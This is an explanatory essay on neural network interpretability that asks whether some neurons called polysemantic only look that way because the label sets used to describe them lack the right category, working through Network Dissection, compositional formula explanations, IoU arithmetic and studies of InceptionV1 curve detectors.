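# Are some "polysemantic" neurons artifacts of the labels used to describe them?

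## What does it mean to call a neuron polysemantic, and why might the verdict be wrong?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer contains many neurons, also called units. A neuron outputs a number, called its activation, for each position in the picture in an image network, or for each word or fragment of a word in a language model. Researchers say that a neuron fires when its activation is high. Training adjusts the connections between layers until the network does its task well, but nobody decides in advance what each neuron should fire on. The field of interpretability tries to work out afterwards what the individual parts respond to.

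Researchers usually start by running a large dataset through the network, recording one neuron's activation on every item, and looking at the items with the highest values, called the neuron's top-activating examples. Sometimes these share an obvious theme, such as dog snouts or the colour red, but often they do not. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) gives two cases from ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. Neuron 1929 fires on lipstick and wild boars, and neuron 1506 fires on clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks.

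Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated features, where a feature is a property of the input that the network represents. The standard explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. But a neuron might also respond to one coherent category for which the person inspecting it has no label. Its examples would then look unrelated, and the person would wrongly call it polysemantic because they lacked the right label.

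### Polysemantic, monosemantic, multifaceted

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues set out most of the vocabulary in *Zoom In* (2020), an essay on the image classifier InceptionV1. Its glossary defines a polysemantic feature as one that responds to "multiple unrelated latent variables". A latent variable is an underlying property of the input, such as the presence of a cat. The glossary calls a feature that responds to only one latent variable "pure", though most later authors say monosemantic. The essay gives the example of a polysemantic neuron that fires on cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Such neurons are a serious obstacle to analysis because, if one with five meanings connects to another with five, a researcher in effect faces 25 connections and cannot consider them one at a time.

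A neuron can fire on different-looking things without being polysemantic. InceptionV1 also has a neuron that fires on dog heads whichever way they face. The glossary uses "multifaceted" for neurons that respond to several different cases, which covers both the dog-head neuron, as a "real" example, and the cat-and-car neuron. The narrower sense, in which a multifaceted neuron's cases share one meaning, is more useful because it distinguishes the dog-head neuron from the cat-and-car neuron.

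Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, a study of neurons in language models, and call neurons of the dog-head kind "faceted". A neuron that fires for knives, forks and spoons is faceted because all three are cutlery, while one that fires for dice and poetry is polysemantic. They concede that this is "currently a subjective definition", because nobody has specified what counts as a shared meaning.

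### Judges and their categories

Two things are related for an observer who has a category that includes both and excludes most other things. In the case of ResNet50's neuron 1506, clock faces and combination locks both have a numbered dial, so someone who thinks of dials will count two themes where someone else counts three. Someone who could also see what dials have in common with long-legged birds, if anything, would count only one theme.

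Definitions of "feature" often have the same dependence. Gurnee and colleagues define a feature as an interpretable property of the input that most humans would recognise, and a monosemantic neuron as one that activates for exactly one feature. Under these definitions, a neuron that tracks a single property most people would not recognise cannot count as monosemantic, however regular its behaviour. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered defining features as human-understandable concepts in *Toy Models of Superposition*, but had misgivings for this reason. If AlphaFold, the protein-folding system, discovered an important chemical structure, that structure would be a feature even though people might not understand it at first. They instead defined features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and they admit this definition is slightly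 circular.

The verdict usually comes from an automatic match against a fixed list of labels, a person looking at examples, or a language model writing a description.

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, describe a way to label neurons automatically using CLIP, a network that maps pictures and phrases to points in one shared space. The method averages the points for the image patches that activate a neuron most, compares the average with each phrase on a predefined list, and assigns the nearest phrase, or none if the similarity falls below a threshold. A neuron that responds to vertical rails can get the right label only if the list has an entry for rails. A short list can also make a neuron look polysemantic. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) counts a neuron as polysemantic if it is among the most active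 30% for more than one class in a dataset. On a set of film reviews with two classes, GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, shows an overlap of more than 60%. But a neuron that responded to film reviews in general, or to expressions of opinion, would be highly active for both classes, and would be counted as polysemantic because those classes are the only labels available.

People have a larger vocabulary, but it varies from person to person. In a user study, Dreyer and colleagues showed participants a neuron's top 20 image patches and asked whether they saw one common theme, two, three or more, or none. The answer depends on which themes occur to the participant. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) reports another user test, in which one person rejected the label "curvy" for a set of images and proposed "sinusoidal". That disagreement is mild, and both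 words name a single theme. A difference in vocabulary would change the number of themes reported only if the pattern were less familiar.

Labelling methods for language models mostly err in the other direction. According to *NeuronScope* (2026), most of them assign each neuron one fixed description, which hides any mixture of meanings. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) describes a labeller that can return several labels. If the candidate labels have a CLIP similarity above 0.81, it keeps only the top one; otherwise it keeps them all as distinct concepts. The threshold therefore defines which concepts count as unrelated, and changing it can turn one concept into two. For one ResNet-50 neuron, the labeller returned polka dots and metal textures, and added that the textures were mainly black and white. A similarity threshold cannot determine whether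 that neuron has two meanings or one (black-and-white texture).

### The argument and its weak point

The case for thinking that some verdicts are wrong runs as follows.

1. A judge calls a neuron polysemantic when its top-activating examples fall into two or more categories that the judge considers unrelated.
2. A judge considers examples related only if the judge has a category that covers them.
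3. Networks learn some categories that their judges lack.
4. Some single neurons encode such a category.
5. A judge without the category will sort the neuron's examples into the nearest familiar ones, and these may seem unrelated.
6. Therefore judges call some neurons polysemantic that in fact encode one category.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that networks have categories people lack. They defend this premise but do not try to prove it. Their best evidence is a chess study in which researchers extracted concepts that were new to people from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human. Four top grandmasters, all winners of a world title, were taught these concepts and were able to learn them.

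The argument above requires only that a judge lack the category when judging the neuron. A judge who has a fixed list of labels, or ten seconds per neuron, can lack a category that a patient writer could describe in a paragraph. The argument therefore holds even if people can describe any concept by combining words they already know. Hewitt and colleagues grant that such a description may exist for any concept, but argue that without a short word it is too cumbersome to use.

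AlphaZero can have an unfamiliar concept without any single neuron encoding it. Some evidence from language models is more direct. Gurnee and colleagues searched a Pythia model for neurons that track passive verbs and found one that fires on all of them. It also fires on adjacent adpositions (words such as "by") and on past participles in clauses that modify a noun. No label in their dataset covers exactly this set, but its members are grammatically related. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that researchers should not assume that a model's categories will be convenient or familiar to humans.

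The same study shows why such cases are hard to classify from scores alone. Recall is the share of labelled cases on which a neuron fires, and precision is the share of its firings that occur on labelled cases. A neuron would have high recall and low precision if it encoded a broader category than the label, or if it encoded the labelled category plus several unrelated ones.

### Some verdicts, or most?

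A few well-documented neurons would be enough to show that some verdicts of polysemanticity are artifacts of the label set, meaning the categories available to the judge. Showing that most are artifacts would require measuring how often such verdicts are wrong across many neurons.

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, come closest to measuring how often a missing category makes a neuron look polysemantic, though only for one category, the word itself. A neuron that responds to the word "bank" can look like a mixture of two concepts because it fires in sentences about lenders and in sentences about riversides. Using 407 words with several senses, they measured how much the active neurons overlapped between pairs of sentences that used the same word in different senses, and between pairs that shared a meaning but not the word. In all nine language models they tested, from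 110 million to 70 billion parameters, sharing the word produced more overlap than sharing the meaning.

Ait Hou and Hwa then adjusted a standard polysemanticity score to account for neurons that detect word forms. In GPT-2, the adjustment reclassified 6.5% of the flagged neurons in one layer and 10.4% on average across layers. This is good support for the modest claim that some neurons are called polysemantic because of the labels used to describe them. Ait Hou and Hwa regard the figures as a conservative lower bound, since they adjusted only for the 50 strongest detectors of each word. Even so, about nine in ten flagged neurons were still classed as polysemantic. They also found that about 57% of the input pairs activating flagged neurons share a word form, but this figure applies only to inputs containing words with several senses, and they warn against reading it as a general rate of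 error. The standard score had left out a category as familiar as the word, but this experiment cannot show how many neurons encode categories that nobody has thought to check for.

A polysemantic neuron can also be mistaken for a monosemantic one, which makes the sweeping claim even harder to establish. Gurnee and colleagues examined a neuron in the smallest Pythia model that fires on a huge variety of unrelated phrases, including "prime factors". But in 16 of its top 20 examples from ten billion tokens (words or word fragments) of text, it fired on one fragment of German words beginning "Schönhe". Anyone who read only those 20 examples would have called it close to monosemantic. More careful inspection could therefore raise the number of neurons judged polysemantic as well as lower it.

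### One category, a mixture, or noise

A judge may find no common theme in a neuron's examples for three different reasons. The neuron may encode one category that the judge has no label for, it may combine separate categories, or its activation may not follow any stable property of the input.

Olah and colleagues use feature visualization to argue that their cat-and-car neuron really does respond to a mixture of features. This method computes an artificial input that makes a neuron fire as strongly as possible. The resulting images contained cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no subtle property common to all of them. This is stronger evidence than a list of photographs, because everything in such an image is there to raise the activation. But a person still has to look at the images and judge that they have no property in common.

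Summary scores tend not to distinguish polysemantic neurons from coherent neurons that the labels fail to describe. Dreyer and colleagues measured how well the neurons of several image classifiers matched lists of expected concepts, and VGG-16, an older network, did poorly. They attribute its low scores partly to polysemantic neurons and partly to neurons that encode something abstract, such as a grey or silver texture. They also propose a measure of "clarity", the average similarity between a neuron's examples, but they compute similarity with a second network, DINOv2. If DINOv2 does not represent the property that the examples share, a coherent neuron will score as low as an incoherent one.

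Noise can also be mistaken for a hidden category. Ait Hou and Hwa discuss one latent of a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active items, called latents, from a large learned dictionary. The latent fires about equally for different senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "cell". Its automatic label mentions adjectives and adverbs of sound or scale, but it fires on 47.5% of all inputs. They conclude that it encodes word form. That conclusion seems too generous, because a latent active on nearly half of all inputs hardly picks out any particular word, and we would also expect noise to fire about equally for a word's different senses.

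### Concepts that nobody can describe

The hypothesis assumes that a category can exist in a network before anyone can name it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, includes that assumption in its definitions. It defines a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can identify across different instances or contexts, and that need not have a natural human description. It defines a neuron as polysemantic if two distinct concepts each produce a large activation, and if intervening on those activations changes the model's behaviour with respect to both. Under these definitions, calling a neuron polysemantic is a claim about the network, and a judge who lacks the right concept can get it wrong.

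The definition is imprecise. It requires distinct concepts but drops the word "unrelated", so the dog-head neuron might count as polysemantic. Olah and colleagues found that InceptionV1 handles left-facing and right-facing heads along separate pathways before joining them, and one could call the two orientations distinct concepts. Also, if a concept needs no description, someone could propose that cats-and-car-fronts is a concept too, and then no neuron is ever polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues resist this, writing that cat and car are features while cat-plus-car seems to be a mixture "in some important sense", but they don't explain what that sense is. The word "reusable" in the survey's definition suggests one explanation. If later layers use a category as a whole for many different purposes, it has some claim to be a single concept, whether or not anyone has a name for it. It has very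 little claim if later layers only ever separate the cats from the cars again.

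## How does a fixed list of labels make an unlisted category look like a mixture?

A fixed list of labels is the easiest label set to study because anyone can check what is on it. If the list has no label for vertical rails, a program may describe a neuron that fires on vertical rails as a mixture of cradles, buses and fire escapes, which tend to have rails. One neuron in a scene classifier received this description from a method simple enough to work through by hand.

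### Matching a neuron to a label

Bau, Zhou and colleagues set out the basic method in *Network Dissection* (2017). It requires pictures already labelled with what they show and where, so they merged five existing collections into one called Broden, for "Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset". The scene labels come from ADE, a set of annotated photographs. The object and part labels come from ADE and two sets based on Pascal, another photograph collection. OpenSurfaces supplied the materials, the Describable Textures Dataset supplied the textures, and a program added the colour names. Broden has labels for 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. Scene and texture labels apply to a whole picture, while most of the others apply to exact pixels. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

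Bau and colleagues also merged labels so that each corresponds to an English word, dropped distinctions of position such as "left" and "top", barred 29 synonyms that they thought too general (such as "machine" for "car"), and kept only labels with at least ten pictures. These rules are sensible for a dataset, but they leave no correct label for a neuron that responds to left legs and not right ones, or to an arrangement of edges that English has no word for.

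The matching then goes as follows.

1. Run every picture through the network and record the neuron's activation at each position.
2. Find the value that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset. The neuron counts as firing wherever it is above that value.
3. Enlarge the neuron's activation map, which is coarser than the picture, until the two are the same size.
4. For each label, compute the intersection over union (IoU). This is the area where the neuron fires and the label applies, divided by the area where at least one of these is true.
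5. Give the neuron the label with the highest IoU.

An IoU of 1 means that the label and the neuron's firing coincide exactly, and 0 means that they don't overlap at all. Bau and colleagues call a neuron a detector for its best label if the IoU is above 0.04. This is lenient, since the two have to share only just over 4% of their combined area. Bau and colleagues report that moving the cutoff changes how many neurons count as detectors but not how networks rank.

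They also say that a neuron which matches a concept missing from Broden will score badly, even if people would understand the concept. In one of their examples, the method gave the label "crosswalk" to a neuron that a person had described as "horizontal lines". If the person was right, the label names only one of the objects that have horizontal lines.

A test with human raters gives some idea of how often this happens. Bau and colleagues used a version of AlexNet, an early image classifier, that recognises places. They selected the neurons for which people had already written descriptions that raters accepted. Raters then looked at 15 image patches for each neuron and judged whether a phrase described most of them. In the highest layer tested, they accepted 91% of the human descriptions and 71% of the Broden labels. In the lowest layer, they accepted 82% of the human descriptions but only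 37% of the labels. Bau and colleagues attributed this to the list, because Broden's colours and textures could match good descriptions for only a minority of the neurons in that layer. For well over half of the selected neurons there, the method failed to find a suitable label even though people could describe them.

The same study supports looking for categories in single neurons. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 neurons in one layer of AlexNet with 256 random combinations of them, chosen to preserve all the layer's information. The combinations matched 80% fewer distinct labels than the neurons did. If labels fitted neurons only by luck, the combinations should have matched about as many. Training seems to line up at least some nameable categories with individual neurons, and there is no obvious reason why it would do this only for the categories in Broden.

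### Formulas in place of single labels

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept this way of scoring but let the description contain more than one label. Their program builds formulas with AND, OR and NOT, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". There are too many formulas to try them all, so it uses a beam search. It first scores each label on its own and keeps the ten best. It then combines each of those with every label on the list, scores the results, and keeps the ten best, repeating this step until the formulas contain ten labels.

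They applied the search to the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, an image classifier trained to sort photographs by type of scene. A convolutional layer computes the same neurons at every position in the picture. Their list had 1,105 labels from Broden, covering scenes, objects, parts and colours but no textures or materials. The mean IoU rose from 0.059 with one label to 0.099 with up to ten.

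When the search used single labels, it also gave many neurons the same description. It assigned "pool table" to 15 of the 512 neurons and "house" to 12. When it used three labels, 97% of the descriptions were unique.

Unit 106 shows that a longer formula can let a reader guess a category missing from the list, provided the list includes enough of its members. The unit's best single label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05, which on its own would suggest a neuron for bullfighting. With ten labels the IoU reached 0.17, and the formula included pitches, volleyball courts, baseball fields, tennis courts and badminton courts, while excluding football fields and railings. Mu and Andreas describe the neuron as a detector of sports fields in general, except football fields.

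However, some of the rise in IoU means very little. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, warn that making the formula longer can raise the IoU artificially. Suppose a formula has an IoU of *s*, and the program uses OR to add a label that doesn't overlap the existing ones. If the new label covers an area *c* and the neuron fires on *a* of it, the formula's overlap with the neuron grows by *a* and their combined area grows by *c* − *a*. The IoU therefore rises whenever *a*/(*c* − *a*) is greater than *s*, which means the neuron must fire on more than *s*/(1 + *s*) of the new label's area. At the average single-label IoU of 0.059, that threshold is only 5.6%.

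This is still about eleven times the rate expected by chance, since the neuron fires on 0.5% of all positions. But a label can reach that rate if only a small minority of its examples contain whatever the neuron responds to. An OR formula therefore lists things that sometimes occur with the neuron's firing, which doesn't show that the neuron responds to each of them as such.

### The vertical-rails neuron in numbers

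In an invented example, a neuron fires on 1,000 image regions, nearly all of which contain vertical rails. The list has labels for cradles, buses and fire escapes, and no region has more than one of these labels. The last row shows what would happen if the list also had a label for vertical rails.

| Description | Regions it covers | Regions where the neuron also fires | Regions covered by either | IoU |
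|---|---|---|---|---|
| cradle | 400 | 150 | 1,250 | 0.12 |
| bus | 500 | 200 | 1,300 | 0.15 |
| fire escape | 300 | 120 | 1,180 | 0.10 |
| bus OR cradle | 900 | 350 | 1,550 | 0.23 |
| bus OR cradle OR fire escape | 1,200 | 470 | 1,730 | 0.27 |
| vertical rails | 1,100 | 900 | 1,200 | 0.75 |

Network Dissection would call this neuron a bus detector, with an IoU nearly four times the cutoff. The formula search would report three unrelated objects. Each step of the search raises the IoU but moves the description further from the right answer, because "bus" at least suggests a single category.

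The neuron also fires differently from a real mixture. The three labels together account for only 470 of the 1,000 regions where it fires, and it fires on fewer than half of the cradles, buses and fire escapes. A neuron that really did respond to those three kinds of object might fire on 950 of the 1,200 labelled regions and on 50 others. The OR formula would then score 0.76, about as high as the "vertical rails" label does for the rails neuron. A good fit is therefore a reason to believe that the neuron is a mixture, while a poor fit suggests that the listed objects are stand-ins for something else, which could be one unlisted category, several, or noise.

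Label-based descriptions nearly always fit real neurons poorly. La Rosa and colleagues used three-label formulas to describe neurons in a ResNet-18 scene classifier. On average, 15% of a neuron's strongest firing fell inside the area its formula described, compared with 14% for the best single label. Missing categories could explain part of the other 85%, but so could the coarseness of the activation maps, which spill over the edges of objects.

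### What the pictures showed

The actual neuron behind this example received the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". Mu and Andreas looked at the pictures and concluded that it detects vertical rails, which they noted Broden does not annotate. Nobody has since annotated vertical rails to test this, so we have no measured value to compare with the example's 0.75, and the conclusion rests on how two people interpreted the pictures.

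They judged a random sample of 128 neurons in the same way, reading each neuron's ten-label formula and looking at the images. They found that 88 neurons (69%) had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that 40 (31%) were polysemantic. The 88 divide as follows.

| What Mu and Andreas found | Neurons | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A shared visual property, with related words in the formula | 50 | towers, bathrooms |
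| A shared visual property, with words that don't look related | 28 | vertical rails |
| A narrower version of something on the list | 10 | water that is not blue |

The 28 neurons in the middle row are the best evidence in this study for the missing-category explanation. Someone who had only the formulas would probably have called them mixtures. With the 40 polysemantic neurons, that makes 68 of 128 (53%) that would look incoherent from the formulas alone, compared with 31% when the images are also shown. This is an inference, since Mu and Andreas didn't ask anyone to judge the formulas without the images. If it is right, about two in five of the apparent mixtures (28 of 68) were artifacts of the vocabulary.

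That estimate may be somewhat high, because it assumes that the words for all 40 polysemantic neurons look unrelated. Unit 4 is a likely exception. Its formula includes courthouses, throne rooms, ballrooms, embassies, columns and chandeliers, which a reader might well sum up as grand buildings. But Mu and Andreas saw the pictures and called the neuron polysemantic, with columns and chandeliers as separate themes, so a list of words can also make a neuron look more coherent than it is.

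Mu and Andreas also published their verdicts on units 0 to 39, an unselected sample that shows what the unlisted properties tend to be like. One neuron responds to debris, and its formula combines slums, toilets, pantries, rubbish and buckets. Others respond to flat areas, empty corridors, dome-like things, things on grass, or "complex white structures", whose formula combines boats, lighthouses, cannons, roller coasters and water towers. A person can describe any of these properties in a few ordinary words after seeing the pictures. They are missing from the list only because nobody thought to annotate them.

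But some of the descriptions are very loose, and people are good at finding themes. "Complex white structures" or "things on grass" might be what anyone would come up with for pictures that have little in common. Mu and Andreas report no second set of judges, and no control in which they judged pictures from neurons that had learned nothing, so some of the 28 could be mixtures that they judged too generously.

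The 40 polysemantic verdicts could also be wrong. Unit 21 counts as a mixture of bookcases and fire stations, and its formula also includes video stores, garage doors and libraries. Shelves and garage doors both consist of repeated rectangular panels, so the unit may be responding to one visual pattern. This is only a guess, and Mu and Andreas had the pictures and didn't see such a pattern, but their count can't rule it out. They say the behaviour their formulas leave unexplained could come from noisy activations, errors by the neuron, or concepts absent from Broden, and they warn against taking the lack of an explanation as proof that the network doesn't encode a concept. Sampling error is a smaller problem, at about eight percentage points either way on the 31%.

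One of their experiments shows that the rails matter to the network's output. They pasted a cradle into a photograph of a street, and the classifier changed its answer to "fire escape", though how reliably depended on the cradle's size and position. This could happen because the network treats any set of vertical bars as evidence of a fire escape. It could also happen if the neuron mixes cradles with fire escapes, since anything that makes such a neuron fire will push the answer the same way. The experiment confirms that the network itself, and not only the formula, links cradles with fire escapes, but it can't show that the network treats them as a single category.

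### When the right label is already on the list

A coherent neuron can be described by a list of unrelated objects even when the label set contains the correct word. Mu and Andreas describe unit 32 as responding to red things. "Red" is one of the 11 colours in Broden, and it was the neuron's best single label, with an IoU of 0.045. But a three-label formula of fire stations, bullrings and boxing rings scored 0.058. The ten-label formula, which added throne rooms, telephone booths, circus tents and buses, scored 0.069 and did not include red.

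The cause is partly arithmetic. A neuron counts as firing on 0.5% of positions. If a label covers a larger share than that, the overlap is at most 0.5% and the combined area is at least the label's share, so the IoU can't exceed 0.5% divided by that share. If red covered 5% of all pixels, it could never score above 0.1, even if the neuron fired only on red. A combination of a few rarer objects that are usually red doesn't face this limit.

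Unit 32 might respond to something narrower than red, such as large patches of strong red, which would make it another case of a missing label. Either way, this method puts broad properties at a disadvantage. Adding "vertical rails" to the list would help the search only if rails were fairly rare in the pictures. If they appeared in every fence, window and staircase, the search might still return the list of objects.

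A low IoU seems to reflect something about the neuron as well as the list. Mu and Andreas found that their scene classifier was more accurate on inputs that activated well-described neurons than on inputs that activated poorly described ones (a correlation of 0.31). This would be hard to explain if the scores depended only on which labels Broden contains. But most of Broden's labels name things that help to recognise a scene, so the neurons that match them well tend to be the ones that are useful for the task.

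They ran the same analysis on a language network that decides whether one sentence follows from another, using common words, parts of speech and the amount of shared wording as labels. There the correlation was −0.60. These labels can describe only superficial clues, and the neurons they describe best are those that rely on such clues. Whether a high score is a good sign therefore depends on which features the labels can describe.

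### Weaker activations

Everything so far concerns the top 0.5% of a neuron's activations. La Rosa and colleagues extended the search to the rest by dividing each neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges, from weakest to strongest, and finding the best three-label formula for each range.

Some neurons have related labels across all five activation ranges. One responds to streets, in increasingly specific contexts as its activation rises. Others have unrelated labels in different ranges, such as a neuron whose labels include windmills, closets and amusement parks. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 randomly chosen neurons by hand and called a neuron polysemantic unless the labels for all five ranges were related. About 85% were polysemantic by this standard, though the researchers caution that the judgement is subjective.

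The new standard is much harder to pass, so the higher figure shouldn't be read as a correction of the earlier 31%. Suppose each range had the 69% chance of looking coherent that Mu and Andreas found for the strongest activations, and that the ranges were independent. Then 16% of neurons would pass in all five ranges, and 84% would fail. The ranges of a single neuron are surely not independent, so the close agreement between this estimate and the higher figure is partly luck. But the calculation shows that the higher figure doesn't require weak activations to be messier than strong ones. Using five formulas also gives a missing label five chances to make a neuron look incoherent.

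The search also often returned much the same few formulas, such as "black OR blue OR grey", for the weakest activations of many different neurons. La Rosa and colleagues conclude that these formulas are defaults that the search returns when the activations are effectively random, rather than a sign that the neurons encode colour. When they ran the search on untrained networks, they found formulas of this kind in every activation range. In the trained ResNet-18, 93% of the weakest ranges had such a formula and none of the strongest did.

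These default formulas have the highest scores. The average IoU was 0.27 in the weakest range and 0.09 in the strongest, because common colours and scattered activations both cover a lot of ground and almost inevitably overlap. Mu and Andreas report a similar case in their language network. Unit 473, whose meaning they list as "unclear", has an IoU of 0.586 with a formula that is true, roughly, when the first sentence contains a noun and the second doesn't contain "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody". So neither a high nor a low IoU establishes whether a neuron has a category.

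### Better searches and longer lists

A poor description could come from the search rather than the list of labels. Beam search discards most formulas early and can't go back, so it may never try the best combination of the available labels. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026; first appeared November 2025) removes this possibility for formulas of up to three labels. Its algorithm calculates the highest and lowest IoU that any extension of a partial formula could reach. It discards a partial formula only when its highest possible IoU is lower than one already guaranteed elsewhere, so the formula that remains at the end must be optimal.

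With Broden's overlapping labels, the beam search missed the optimum for 9% of neurons in a ResNet, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet, another image classifier. For the neurons where the two methods disagreed, though, the mean IoU rose only slightly, from 0.073 to 0.077 in the ResNet and from 0.039 to 0.041 in DenseNet. The DenseNet average crossed the 0.04 cutoff for a detector only because it was already just below it.

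Many of the changes are to the wording. One formula went from "(table OR sink) AND white" to "(white AND table) OR sink", which would not make the neuron seem any more or less like a mixture. The paper's main analysis doesn't count polysemantic neurons again, but gains this small give little reason to expect a different total. Even the best possible short formula fits badly, so the poor fit must come from the labels, the way of scoring them, or the neurons themselves.

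The other paper from November 2025, *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025), changes the labels by replacing the human annotators with a segmentation model, a network that marks the pixels belonging to whatever concept a user names. A user who suspects that a category is missing can type it in, generate its outlines and rerun the search.

They first gave the model the same label names that human annotators had used for the ADE photographs. In the strongest activation range, the resulting descriptions shared only 56% of their labels with those based on human outlines. Some differences were trivial, such as "videoplayer" for "cdplayer", and some were errors, such as labeling vertical tanks as arcade machines. In one case the two methods labeled different objects in different pictures, but the pictures had very similar visual patterns that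 the list had no label for. As in the vertical-rails example, two imperfect ways of applying the same list produced different labels for what looks like a single unlisted property.

Adding a label can repair such a description. Neuron 1 in their scene classifier seemed to respond to shops and shop windows, but their list had neither label, and the neuron's formula consisted of "trade name" and its synonyms, with an IoU of 0.093. When they added the missing labels, the new formula included them and the IoU rose. Mu and Andreas also described a neuron 1, quite possibly the same one, in a network of the same design trained on the same task. The best single label for it in Mu and Andreas's list was "shop window". If it is the same neuron, its description changed from shop windows to brand names because the second list lacked that label.

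The wrong list can also produce a neat but false description. La Rosa and Gilpin used human-annotated scene photographs to describe neurons in a network trained only to tell bird species apart. The best matches included "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22. Both scores are far above the cutoff for a detector, but the network's training pictures would not be expected to produce a neuron for either object. When 100 people rated the labels' relevance to the task from 1 to 5, the scene labels averaged 1.51 and labels chosen for birds averaged 4.30.

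This paper's main analysis doesn't include a new count of polysemantic neurons either. It shows that some descriptions change when the list does, and that the shop neuron's description moves towards a single clear category, but not how many verdicts of polysemanticity would change. The method also requires a user who suspects what is missing and a segmentation model that can find it. La Rosa and Gilpin report that current models are weak on visual patterns because their developers have mostly built them to outline objects. If a user added "vertical rails" to the list, for example, the model might still mark the whole cradle.

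## What do curve detectors and other puzzling image neurons show?

Researchers have studied a few neurons far more closely than Mu and Andreas studied the vertical-rails neuron, and the ones they know best respond to curves. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) examined ten neurons in layer 3b, an early layer of the image classifier InceptionV1. Each seems to respond to curved lines at its own orientation. They expected to spend a week on the whole family but spent months. They studied neuron 379, which they write as 3b:379, in the most detail.

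The researchers picked curves partly because curves are easy to draw and because so few layers separate these neurons from the input that it is possible to trace all the connections. They also hoped to persuade people who doubted that neurons track describable properties of images at all. InceptionV1 was trained only to name what is in a photograph, so any curve detectors in it formed without anyone designing them.

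### A neuron that could pass for a clock detector

Many of the photographs that most strongly activate neuron 3b:379 show clocks. A program with a list of object names might well label the neuron "clock", and it might report a mixture if wheels and dinner plates scored nearly as well. Cammarata and colleagues use the clocks to warn that a neuron's activation on a patch of a photograph is a single number, which doesn't show what part of the patch produced it.

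To find the part responsible, they used attribution. InceptionV1 computes the value of 3b:379 by multiplying the activation of each neuron in the previous layer, 3a, by a weight and adding up the products. Each product is one 3a neuron's contribution. For a given photograph, they computed an artificial image that would excite the 3a neurons in proportion to their contributions. These images showed curves, so 3b:379 seems to fire on the rim of a clock rather than on clocks as such.

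Feature visualization of 3b:379 itself gave the same result. Every run produced curves, even when the researchers added a diversity term, which rewards differences between the images in a batch. If the neuron responded about equally to two kinds of thing, the images should have shown both.

But feature visualization finds only the most extreme inputs, and a neuron could have a second, weaker trigger that never appears in them. Cammarata and colleagues therefore looked at photographs from the whole range of 3b:379's weighted sums. When the sum is negative, which happens about 89% of the time, the network replaces it with zero and the neuron doesn't fire. The highest sums came from curves much like the ones in the feature visualization. Low positive sums came from curves that were too flat or slightly off angle, and sums near zero mostly came from straight lines or pictures with no arcs. The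 most negative sums came from curves turned more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation. One would expect this pattern from a single category with better and worse examples.

### Curves that the labeller missed

Nick Cammarata then sorted more than 800 image patches by hand, without seeing how strongly each one activated the neuron. The sample had equal numbers from each band of activation, so it included as many of the rare strong activations as of the common weak ones. He used four groups:

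- curves, which matched the orientation in the feature visualization and crossed most of the patch
- imperfect curves, which were similar but had a significant defect, such as being too flat or having a corner in the arc
- opposing curves, which were more than 45 degrees off
- unrelated images, which had no curve

The groups separated cleanly by activation, with one awkward exception. Many of the patches that made the neuron fire were in the "unrelated" group.

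How much this matters depends on how one counts. Most of the neuron's firings are very weak, so one would learn almost nothing about the strong ones from a simple count. Cammarata and colleagues instead measured each group's contribution to the neuron's expected activation, multiplying each level of activation by how often it occurs. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 on 90 images and 30 on three others. The three strong images are about 3% of the firings but supply half of the total output. For 3b:379, curves and imperfect curves supplied 55% of the expected activation.

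Cammarata and colleagues think the other 45% comes from labelling errors and from noisy images that make the neuron misfire, though it could also be a sign of a second meaning. When they applied attribution to the patches that activated the neuron but didn't look like curves, they found faint curves in many of them. After looking at hundreds of pictures of curves, Cammarata had begun to see afterimages and couldn't tell them from faint curves in the pictures. The researchers write that in such cases the neuron seems to be "a superhuman curve detector".

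This judge had the right label, had helped define it, and was looking only for examples of it, but he still put some real examples in the wrong group. The missing-category explanation doesn't cover this kind of error, since it concerns judges who lack the right label. A neuron can therefore look less coherent than it is even when its category is on the list. Such errors are presumably more common when the annotator is rushed or the category is less familiar than a curve.

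However, the attribution images are not a fully independent check on the labels. Olah and colleagues found that the strongest connections into these neurons come from earlier curve detectors, and that the positive weights are arranged along a curve. An image built from those contributions tends to contain pieces of a curve whatever was in the photograph. If a patch of fur excited a few of the right inputs, the attribution image might show a faint curve there too. Cammarata and colleagues also give no count of the faint curves, so curves could account for anywhere from a little above 55% to nearly all of the activation. A second, independent labeller would have helped narrow this range.

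### Drawn curves and rotated photographs

Photographs of clear curves are rare, so the researchers also drew curves, varying their orientation and curvature. Some of these drawings raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. The drawings that activated the neuron most matched the feature visualization, and colour made little difference. But tiny changes in orientation or curvature sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations. A detector this fragile could plausibly misfire on some photographs, which would account for part of the unexplained 45%.

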